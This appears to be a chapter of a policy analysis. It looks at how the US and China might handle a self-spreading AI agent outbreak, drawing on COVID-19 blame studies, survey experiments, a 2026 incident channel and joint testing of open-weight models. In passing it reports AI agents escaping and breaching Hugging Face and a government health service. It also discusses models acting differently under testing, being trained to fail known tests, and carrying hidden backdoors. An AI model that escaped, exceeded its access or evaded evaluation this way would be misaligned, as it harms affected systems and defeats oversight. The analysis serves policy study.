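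American restrictions could weaken the case for caution in another way. If the United States bans Chinese models regardless of what they can do, Moonshot gains nothing in the American market by making its next model worse at hacking. A limit based on how well models hack in tests would give Moonshot a reason to reduce that ability further.

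## Whether blaming a rival country raises hostility: COVID-19 and survey evidence

If Americans held China responsible for an outbreak, they might want to punish it just when the two governments needed to work together. In the worked game, blaming the model's maker does not stop a race that is already under way. Many people fear that blame would do worse and make the two countries more hostile than before.

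COVID-19 is the closest precedent involving the United States and China. The disease crossed borders, its origin was uncertain, China withheld evidence and each side accused the other. But it killed millions of people, so it probably caused more anger than a small AI outbreak would.

### How people explain a rival's accident

*Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2020) reviews research in which people blamed others more for harm that seemed intended or foreseeable, and sometimes invented a culprit where none existed. Blame aimed at a particular group also moves people to act more than diffuse blame does, even when diffuse blame fits the facts better. After an outbreak, people would more easily direct their anger at "a careless company in Beijing" than at "the way everybody trains agents".

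People also tend to explain their own side's accidents by circumstances, such as bad luck or confusion, and a rival's by malice or habitual carelessness. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In July 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. Both militaries had apparently mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. President Reagan called the Soviet shooting a "crime against humanity" and the American one a "terrible human tragedy". Newsweek's covers read "Murder in the Air" in 1983 and "Why It Happened" in 1988. The cases differed in other ways, since the American ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time and the Soviet pilot was not under attack, but people look for such circumstances when their own side is at fault.

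Asking people to imagine the rival's point of view may not reduce hostility. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on American competition with China, Abbe (2026) considers the exercise necessary but warns that it can amplify a conflict. Ryan Brutger, Joshua Kertzer and Kai Quek tested it in matching survey experiments in China and the United States. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, both publics tended to overlook how their own country's defensive acts look to the other side, and taking the other side's perspective could backfire when people felt their identity or goals were threatened.

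Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between defensive and offensive preparations, and the fact that each side may fear the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. So if an American president said after an accident in China that it could have happened in California, the statement might persuade few people.

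### Withheld evidence and mutual accusation

Chinese secrecy about COVID-19 began before the American accusations. In early January 2020, Chinese health authorities told laboratories not to publish findings about the new virus without permission. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome anyway on 11 January. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the disease to Wuhan, and President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus".

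Even so, the World Health Organization (WHO) got some access. Its member states, including China, agreed in 2020 that it should study the virus's origin. WHO (2025) recounts that international and Chinese experts ran a joint mission in China in January and February 2021. The international experts had trouble getting raw data on the earliest patients. That July, WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China refused.

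WHO then set up a panel of 27 independent experts, which published its conclusions in June 2025. The panel thought the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had still not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or information about safety at the city's laboratories. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin, but had received neither the reports nor the underlying data, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The panel's members disagreed among themselves, and Global News reported that one resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

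The accusations continued after the emergency ended. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus, and in April 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the argument started again in July 2026 with the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former American health official.

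Blame may well have made China less willing to open its laboratories in 2021, since by then any embarrassing discovery would have helped its accusers. But it can't explain the secrecy of January 2020, which came before the accusations. A government that hides bad news by habit would probably do so in an AI outbreak as well, even if Washington asked for information without blaming it.

### What cooperation survived

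The dispute damaged WHO most. In 2020 Trump accused it of being under China's control and began to withdraw the United States. President Biden reversed this in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. He cited WHO's handling of the pandemic and the size of American contributions compared with China's. Trump has also left agreements unrelated to COVID-19, including the Paris climate agreement, so he might have left WHO anyway.

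Scientific cooperation between the two countries declined but did not stop. In April 2020 the American government ended a grant that had paid for research on bat viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it had already cut the staff of its disease-control agency in China from about 47 to 14 in the years before the pandemic. The two countries' general agreement on scientific cooperation, which dates from 1979, lapsed in August 2024. They signed a new one that December, 11 days after a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The new agreement covers only basic research and excludes sensitive technologies, but concern about competition explains that limit better than the pandemic does.

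Some hostile acts followed directly from blame. The state of Missouri sued China in April 2020 and five years later won a judgment of about $24 billion, which China rejects. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin, China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley. Chinese officials said the two were unconnected, and they had begun the barley investigation in 2018, but many Australians concluded from the timing that the duties were retaliation.

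The measures that most shaped the rivalry are harder to connect with COVID-19. The United States began imposing its main tariffs on China in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019, before the pandemic. It introduced sweeping controls on chip exports to China in 2022, but on military grounds. In 2020 the US administration considered using tariffs to punish China for the pandemic, yet neither country withdrew from the trade deal they had signed that January, even though China bought much less than it had promised.

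### How much the pandemic changed opinion

American opinion of China was already getting worse before the pandemic. Lin (2021), in *COVID-19 and American Attitudes toward U.S.-China Disputes*, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a negative view of China rose from 47% in 2017 to 60% in 2019, 66% in March 2020 and 73% in July 2020. Half of the 26-point rise came before the pandemic, so the pandemic can account for at most 13 points. Lee (2020) reports that attitudes did not change during March, while the virus was spreading fast, and that the trade war and the Trump administration's constant criticism of China might be responsible for the worsening opinion. The last seven points came between March and July, when the pandemic was disrupting daily life in the United States and politicians were arguing about whom to blame.

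In the July survey, 78% of Americans said China's initial handling of the outbreak deserved a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the pandemic, according to KALW (2020), a San Francisco radio station. That question was about what China did once people were ill. After an AI outbreak, people may also care less about who trained the model than about whether the developer and its government hid what they knew.

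In Lin's survey, Americans who blamed only the Chinese government were more likely to favour higher tariffs and a harder line in the South China Sea than those who blamed both governments. This held after Lin controlled for how nationalistic and hawkish respondents were. It is only a correlation, and some people may have blamed China because they already wanted to confront it.

Chinese opinion of the United States also fell, although few Chinese people could have seen themselves as victims of an American accident. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Declining Chinese attitudes toward the United States amid COVID-19*, combined four studies and found a marked decline between late 2019 and the end of 2022. In daily survey data, unfavourable views rose as Chinese attention to the American epidemic grew, a pattern that did not hold for other countries. The close timing makes it harder to explain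 the decline by the trade war alone. But constant news of American deaths could have made people see the United States as incompetent rather than to blame for the outbreak.

*The soft power cost of COVID-19 in OECD countries* (Thomas, 2025) estimates that the pandemic lowered opinion of both China and the United States in 12 mostly rich countries. Opinion of China fell further in most of them, but not in Germany, Italy or South Korea. Since the first known cases were in China, suspicion about the origin can't explain why the United States lost favour too. Governments can lose support by handling a disaster badly, even if it started elsewhere.

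### An experiment on blaming China for COVID-19

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding at random who hears which explanation. Between 29 April and 3 May 2020, Bolsen and colleagues assigned 1,071 Americans from an online work site to four groups of about 270. One group read that the virus had jumped from animals to people, possibly at a market in Wuhan. Another read that it had leaked from a Wuhan laboratory that researched biological weapons. A third read both explanations, and a control group read nothing. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

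The experiment changed the explanation but kept the country the same, since both stories began in Wuhan. The laboratory story is maker-specific because it attributes the outbreak to careless or hostile work by particular people. The animal story is closer to a shared-cause explanation because its readers were told that animal viruses had infected people before and would do so again.

The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's. Bolsen and colleagues report the effect that runs through people's beliefs about the origin separately from the effect that doesn't. The last two columns show the two effects combined.

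| Story | Belief in a laboratory origin | Wish to penalise China | Support for research on animal viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal origin | −0.33 | −0.13 | +0.17 |
| Laboratory origin | +0.40 | +0.24 | −0.20 |
| Both | +0.24 | −0.10 | +0.06 |

The laboratory story changed what people believed, and people who believed it wanted to penalise China much more. Each extra point of belief was associated with 0.63 points more support for making China pay or letting others sue it, and 0.22 points less support for research into viruses of this kind, which might prevent the next pandemic wherever it began. This matches the fear about AI outbreaks quite closely, because people who blamed the maker were more supportive of punishment and less supportive of dealing with a common cause.

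The effect of reading the story was much weaker than that link suggests. The story moved belief by only 0.40 points, so it raised the wish to penalise China by about a quarter of a point. The margin of error is at least as large, so the story may have had no effect on that wish. People who already disliked China may have been more willing both to believe in a leak and to demand money. The belief scale also included a question about whether the Chinese government had created the virus as a weapon, so it mixed suspicion of an accident with suspicion of an attack.

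One short article is a much weaker treatment than months of speeches and news coverage. Its readers had also been hearing both explanations for weeks, so it was less likely to change their minds. The results moderately support the idea that a maker-specific explanation and a wish to punish are correlated, and weakly support the idea that the explanation causes the wish.

### Experiments on naming a cyberattacker

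An AI outbreak would look more like a cyberattack than a disease, at least in its first days. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between two invented attacks, each paired with a response. For example, the intelligence services might be 70% certain that China was responsible for the first attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the second. The scenarios also varied in the kind of retaliation and the risk of escalation.

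Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) found that people generally wanted about 60% certainty before they supported retaliation, but the threshold depended on the suspect. At 50% certainty, they were more inclined to support retaliation against China than against Britain. The suspect's identity mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. The intelligence services had presumably already considered that, without other evidence, a rival is a more likely culprit than an ally when they arrived at 50%, so participants who applied that reasoning again were counting it twice.

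In an AI outbreak, officials could easily be 99% sure that the agents run on a Chinese model but have no idea who launched them. If the public hears only that investigators are 99% sure the agents are Chinese, people may think investigators are more than certain enough to justify retaliation. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that people who can't tell who is behind an attack rely on a narrow range of political leaders' explanations and blame familiar enemies. If so, the first official to speak on television might have a lot of influence.

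Blaming a rival doesn't always make Americans want to retaliate, though. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* describes a public sceptical of retaliation after a major 2020 breach of government networks, which American officials attributed to Russia. *Responding to Uncertainty* reviews earlier experiments in which people were less supportive of retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, and preferred restraint after interference in elections. They were more willing to retaliate when a cyberattack killed people. An outbreak that only filled servers with unwanted programs might therefore cause much less anger than one that shut down hospitals.

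### Surveys about AI that mention China

No published experiment appears to describe an AI accident and vary whose model caused it. The closest is an older American experiment on messages about an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes from it that people warning of the dangers of such a race must also explain the policy trade-offs.

In recent polls, Americans mostly still support limits on AI when China is mentioned. In an April 2026 survey, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most proposals with the strongest objection to them and found that support for oversight held across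 several wordings. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but including the strongest objection is a fairly demanding way to test support.

Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from fear of AI itself. An outbreak on a Chinese model could worsen that view, but the existing polls can't predict how support for limits would then change, because pollsters asked about China getting ahead and not about a Chinese model that had just damaged American hospitals.

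Chinese respondents favour regulation too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the seven countries as a whole, people preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. Some Chinese participants may have given answers they thought their government would like. The questions also concerned rules in general, with no recent accident to blame on a foreign country.

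### Where an AI outbreak would differ from the pandemic

In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff compares OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face with the unproven theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He writes that human error and hubris, not malice, would be to blame in both cases. But investigators could establish much more about an AI outbreak than they have about COVID-19.

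Scientists everywhere could study the virus once its genome was public, but nobody has found its parent virus. If an outbreak's model derived from an open-weight model, the parent would be a published file, and the two governments could hardly dispute which model it was. They could still dispute whether the developer had ignored warnings. Settling that would require the developer's internal records, which Beijing could withhold as it withheld those of the Wuhan laboratories.

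If Americans blamed China for COVID-19 largely because of how it handled the first weeks, a developer that quickly admitted its model had caused an outbreak might prevent a good deal of anger. OpenAI named its own models five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which ended speculation that a hostile state was responsible. But OpenAI was admitting fault to another American company, and the harm was modest. A Chinese developer would probably need its government's permission to admit fault for damage in the United States, and it would expect lawsuits and sanctions. If a stranger launched the agents using an open-weight model, the developer might have nothing to admit.

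### Cases where blame and cooperation coexisted

If blame turns a shared danger into rivalry, Americans should become more hostile to China after an outbreak on a Chinese model than after an identical one on an American model, and the two governments should then cooperate less. The first prediction would fail if people directed their anger at AI companies in general, as many American voters and legislators did in 2026. The second would fail if officials kept working with their Chinese counterparts despite public anger at China.

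Experiments in China suggest that hostile feelings need not prevent cooperation. Samuel Chan and Kai Quek tested the arguments that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. According to the University of Hong Kong, the arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival in practice, even when people's feelings about that rival did not change. The arguments worked less well on very patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could easily see that the government was trying to persuade them. In an earlier experiment, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese people about a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader accepted United Nations mediation and fell if he gave way to American military threats. Beijing might likewise find it easier to share outbreak evidence with an international body than with an American government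 threatening sanctions.

The Soviet Union and the United States did something similar after the Korean airliner was shot down. The American government never withdrew its accusation, but in 1985 the two countries and Japan agreed to connect their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific so that controllers could quickly identify a civilian aircraft that had strayed. The agreement covered one narrow danger, and neither side had to admit fault or give up any weapons. It took nearly two years to negotiate, much longer than governments would have in an AI outbreak.

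## Whether shared exposure leads to joint limits

People in the United States and China run the same open-weight models, so either country could suffer from an outbreak on a model that the other's developers published. Neither government can clear infected machines outside its own borders. If both understand this, the argument goes, they should want joint limits on what anyone may release, whatever they think of each other.

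Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made this case in The Wire China after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They point out that although China blocks Hugging Face, Chinese companies made 41% of the models downloaded from it. They expect that a serious incident with a powerful open model would cause a backlash in both countries, threatening an industry that both governments want.

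### What earlier shared dangers produced

Governments have faced software that spread across borders before. Conficker, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. Infected machines checked for instructions at a long list of web addresses that changed every day. Defenders tried to block or register those addresses first, which required help from the organisations that run national domains. China's domain organisation, CNNIC, joined Microsoft and several American security companies in the effort. They made the program much harder to use, but it stayed on many machines for years because nobody could make the owners remove it.

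The WannaCry ransomware is a closer analogy for the argument about limits. In May 2017 it spread to about 150 countries using a hacking tool that the American NSA had developed and failed to keep secret. It disrupted Chinese universities and petrol stations as well as British hospitals. Washington blamed North Korea, so the tool and the attackers apparently came from different countries. China and the United States had both been exposed, but they did not agree to any limit on keeping such tools. That November the American government published its own rules for deciding which software flaws to keep secret, and it continued to keep some.

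Chernobyl led to agreements, but governments found it much easier to promise warnings than to accept limits. Soviet officials did not announce the April 1986 accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994, and it leaves each state to regulate its own plants. The agreements that Washington and Beijing made in 2026 have so far followed the same order, without a disaster to prompt them.

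### The incident channel of September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. Xi began a state visit to the United States three days later.

The White House announced the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

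The Chinese statement, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical on these points and lists the dialogue and the channel as its seventh item. But it refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". This probably makes no difference, since Trump uses that term for AI in general. Still, an American official who did not want to report an accident with an ordinary coding model could argue that the model was not super intelligent.

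Neither government defined "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American text does not define the term and that Washington had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. The governments also did not explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

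Washington and Moscow were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A possible detonation is fairly easy to recognise, whereas AI incidents range from a model that cheats on a test to agents that take over a port. EconoTimes mentions a case between these extremes, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted a call, but Washington could have decided that the incident didn't threaten national security.

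The definition of an outbreak could be quite simple. Each government could promise to call the other when it has good evidence that agents are copying themselves onto machines without the owners' permission and that some of those machines are in the other country. This definition would exclude most cheating and ordinary cybercrime. It would also avoid an argument about intent, because investigators may not know for weeks whether anybody is directing the agents.

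In September, neither country accepted a limit on training, releasing or using a model. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Some observers valued the agreement mainly for the routine contact it might create. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, may be right that such working-level steps suggest an effort to make stability more durable, as he told the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

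### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Expectations rose before the leaders met again in November. In a speech in New York, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no date for starting the channel. The Chinese broadcaster's site 凤凰网 covered the speech under the headline *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (roughly, "Bessent: US will focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during APEC"). Its coverage emphasised his hope that the two countries would build the channel together, while American and Singaporean headlines were about staying "clear-eyed".

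Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The guardrails do not appear in the Chinese account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on superintelligence but described no agreed mechanism.

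Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing confirms this, it would be a real limit on how both countries use AI, and broader than the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it would not restrict what developers train or publish. It also applies to what commanders order, so it would not cover rogue agents, which act without orders. Human control over consequential cyberattacks, one of the experts' proposals in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, would address the problem more directly, because it would limit the use of agents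 that can break into networks by themselves.

On the day he agreed to minimum guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed strong regulation to control AI. "Frankly, I won't allow that," he said. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treated his position and Xi's as opposites. But Trump could reject global rules and still make a deal with China alone. Such a deal would cover the current developers of the strongest open-weight models, but not a European developer that caught up.

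The American rule on chips and rented computing power, announced three days earlier, took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction between the rule and the agreement on military AI. He told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to be warned about Chinese accidents while slowing Chinese progress.

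### Who would call, and with what evidence

As Bessent described the channel, each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The government of the country the model came from would therefore be the one to give notice, even if the other government knew more about the incident.

| Model behind the outbreak | Who should call | What the caller could offer | What the other side might doubt |
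|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American model | Washington | The developer's logs and a promise to cut off access | Whether the logs are complete, and whether American intelligence launched the agents |
| American open-weight model | Washington, unless Chinese victims notice first | Advice from the developer; perhaps captured weights | Whether a stranger really launched the agents |
| Chinese open-weight model | Beijing, unless American victims notice first | Advice from the developer; perhaps captured weights | Whether Beijing is directing the agents |

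When the model is closed and American, Washington could have the most to offer but might not know that it should call. Suppose the channel had already existed in July, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese site for sharing models instead of Hugging Face. Chinese officials might have called on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Washington would have asked the American developers, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. American officials would have denied responsibility in good faith for four days. When they called back to correct themselves, their Chinese counterparts might have assumed they had been lying. American officials would do better to answer a first enquiry with "we don't know yet" and a date by which developers will have searched their logs.

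The logs would also be hard to share. Beijing would want to see the agents' requests and reasoning, but these could reveal how the American model finds and exploits software flaws. If Washington removed those passages, Chinese investigators would have reason to distrust the rest.

If the agents ran on an open-weight model, captured weights would show where the model came from, but the two governments would still argue about who launched the agents. If the model were Amazon's Ergo, Beijing might suspect that American intelligence had chosen a public model because anyone could have launched agents on it.

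The Chinese open-weight case looks the worst suited to the channel. The agents may be doing most of their damage in the United States, so American officials would probably know about them before Moonshot did. Either Beijing would call about an outbreak it had learned of from the news, or Washington would call first and Beijing would have to decide whether Washington was asking for help or making an accusation. An admission could also bring sanctions on a leading Chinese company. Chinese officials would have little to gain from calling, so they might wait.

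Even governments that distrust each other could both use a list of infected machines and a description of how the agents got in. This information would help defenders whether or not they believed the caller's account of the cause. But a list of infected machines in China would show Beijing what the Americans can see inside Chinese networks, so American agencies might hesitate to send it. Chinese agencies would have the same reason to hesitate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. It would be better for the two governments to decide what that includes before an outbreak.

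### Why Beijing did not answer in 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace. On 3 February Beijing expressed regret and described it as a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down the next day. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The two presidents did not agree to resume high-level military talks until that November.

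The equipment worked, but Chinese officials chose not to use it. They had been talking before the balloon came down, and stopped after the United States had accused China of spying and used force. The refusal may have been partly habit, since Chinese officials tend to wait until the top leadership has settled on a position. Still, the timing suggests that the order of American actions would matter in an outbreak. If the United States banned Moonshot's models before asking for the company's help, it could hardly count on getting it.

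The balloon also shows how an explanation can fail to persuade even if it is partly true. Beijing said that the balloon was a "weather airship" that had accidentally gone off course. Some American officials later thought that unusual winds really had pushed it off its planned route, but still believed that it carried surveillance equipment. After an outbreak, Chinese officials might truthfully say that nobody in China had launched the agents, but American officials who remembered the balloon would have little reason to believe them.

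Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for giving notice, one country might mistake a technical event for an attack. A channel that did not depend on the leaders could reduce this danger. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have run centres that exchange routine notices about missiles and inspections, so the staff on each side are used to hearing from the other. Engineers in Washington and Beijing could likewise exchange regular notices about minor AI incidents, in a fixed format and without any statement about blame. Then an urgent notice could reach someone able to act on it while the politicians were still deciding what to say. Beijing could still order its engineers to stay silent, but it would have to make that decision, and it would lose a useful source of warnings.

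This kind of channel might help stop an outbreak, but it would not help prevent one. Prevention would require the governments to limit what developers release.

### Testing published models together

Loke and Casper propose a working group of policy and technical experts from both countries, advised by leading developers. It would begin by sharing concerns and practices. It might then agree on standards for high-risk open-weight models, and eventually on "red lines" that models must not cross. Each government already does some of this work. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models, and a research institute linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. China's internet regulator has also urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly.

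Under a joint limit, the two governments might agree that developers may not publish a model if, with its safeguards removed, agents running on it can take over machines and install copies of themselves in more than a set share of attempts. A developer would have its model tested in its own country, then publish the weights and the test results together. Testers in the other country would download the weights, repeat the tests and object if the agents succeeded much more often than the published results showed.

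The last step is much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one. Both countries can use a checksum to confirm that they are testing the same file. Without the developer's permission, testers can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model to see how much more dangerous it becomes, and repeat disputed tests freely. With a closed model, they would depend on the developer's service, and the developer could change the model the next day or treat the testers' accounts differently from its customers'. To check independently, Chinese testers would need a copy of the weights, which no American developer would hand over.

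Loke and Casper conclude that countries can check open-weight models without blind trust or special infrastructure. They are right about published models, but this check comes after release. Testers in Washington could prove within days that Moonshot had broken the limit, but the model would already be on thousands of computers. The limit would work through the consequences of breaking it, such as a ban on the developer's future models or the end of the agreement. In terms of the worked game, quick detection reduces what a country gains by cheating but does not undo the damage.

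Checking before release would require more trust. Moonshot could announce the checksum in advance and let American testers use the model on Moonshot's servers for two weeks. When the weights came out, the testers could confirm that the file matched the checksum and behaved like the model they had used. Until then, they would have to trust that Moonshot had given them the right model, though a mismatch would later give them proof of cheating. Moonshot would also learn from the testers' questions which abilities worry the Americans most.

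Honest testers could also disagree. Suppose the limit is a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a model's true rate is exactly 25%. If each government chose its own 41 tasks (the number CAISI used in one of its tests of Kimi K3) of similar difficulty, chance alone could produce results from about 12% to 38%. With 400 tasks, the range would shrink to about 21% to 29%. Governments that already distrust each other would need large tests and a margin around the limit, or one would soon accuse the other of cheating when their scores differed only by chance.

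The two governments could avoid part of this disagreement by using the same tasks. But a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping it good at hacking. Good tests of hacking also contain realistic methods of attack, and neither government would want to show the other its best methods.

### What testing can't establish

Testing can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Testers see only the abilities they manage to draw out. Somebody might later build better software around the model, or fine-tune it on better examples, and get agents that spread far more effectively than any the testers saw. A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. And if its developer has hidden a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, testers who don't know the phrase could run thousands of tests without finding the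 backdoor, even with all the weights.

Testers can also learn little from the weights about how a developer trained the model. American testers could measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, but they could not confirm that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, or that it had not used banned chips. An agreement should therefore limit what a published model can do rather than how it is trained, since a promise about training would constantly lead to accusations.

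The largest gap in a joint limit on releases is that it wouldn't cover models that nobody publishes. Moonshot could obey the limit and keep a much stronger model on its own servers, as American developers already do. Inspectors would have no file to download, and the Chinese army might have access to a model that Americans had never seen. The limit could therefore make an unstoppable outbreak less likely but leave the race for the strongest private models unchanged. Some officials might regard that as an advantage, because they could accept the limit without giving up the race. But agents running on a private model can also escape, as OpenAI's did, and thieves can steal the model.

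### Who would lose by a common limit

The same limit on open-weight models would affect the two countries very differently. The best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so a strict limit would mostly block Chinese models. In early December, a general index put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points and Ergo at 323. A limit at 330 would have blocked Kimi, the Chinese model, and allowed Ergo, the American one. A limit at 320 would have blocked both, but Claude Fable 5.2, at 368, would have stayed on sale because Anthropic does not publish its weights. A sensible limit would use tests of hacking and self-copying instead of a general index, but the Chinese would still see that it favored the United States.

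Beijing would also give up a strategic benefit. Loke and Casper write that Chinese policymakers value open-weight AI partly because it weakens the effect of American chip controls and helps industry modernise faster. If a limit stopped Chinese developers from giving foreign customers models to run themselves, and the chip controls stayed in place, American companies would probably win those customers.

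Some American companies would lose too, including Amazon, Nvidia and the start-ups that build on free Chinese models. Companies in other countries would have to pay for a closed model or use a weaker one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would face less competition from free models. This is why Loke and Casper warn that either government may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons. An American proposal that matched exactly what the leading American companies want would look like such a weapon.

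Washington could offer something in return, such as access to rented chips for developers that obey the limit, or outside tests of closed American models. But Bessent kept chip controls out of the September talks, and Chinese testers can't check closed models. He may have expected a dispute over chips to block the incident channel, and he may well have been right. Still, a modest agreement on warnings can leave out chip controls, the main subject of the dispute, more easily than a limit that would deprive China of its best exports.

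### Signs of worry in Beijing

A limit that sets China back more than the United States could still appeal to Beijing if its leaders were worried enough about losing control of AI. China's first AI Safety Governance Framework described that risk in September 2024, nearly two years before the Hugging Face breach and the American calls to slow down. It said AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 3.0, from September 2026, warned about a "self-accelerating trend".

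Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the essay is hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners.

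American sceptics can point out that the Qiushi essay is about global governance, where Beijing wants more influence. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and rules that many countries write together would constrain the leading country most. The sceptics can also note that China has not stopped anyone from publishing a model. The first two versions of the framework were guidance, not law. A few weeks after the essay appeared, Gao Wen said that development is paramount, so even if the essay reflects real fear among some leaders, those leaders may not decide how fast Chinese companies go.

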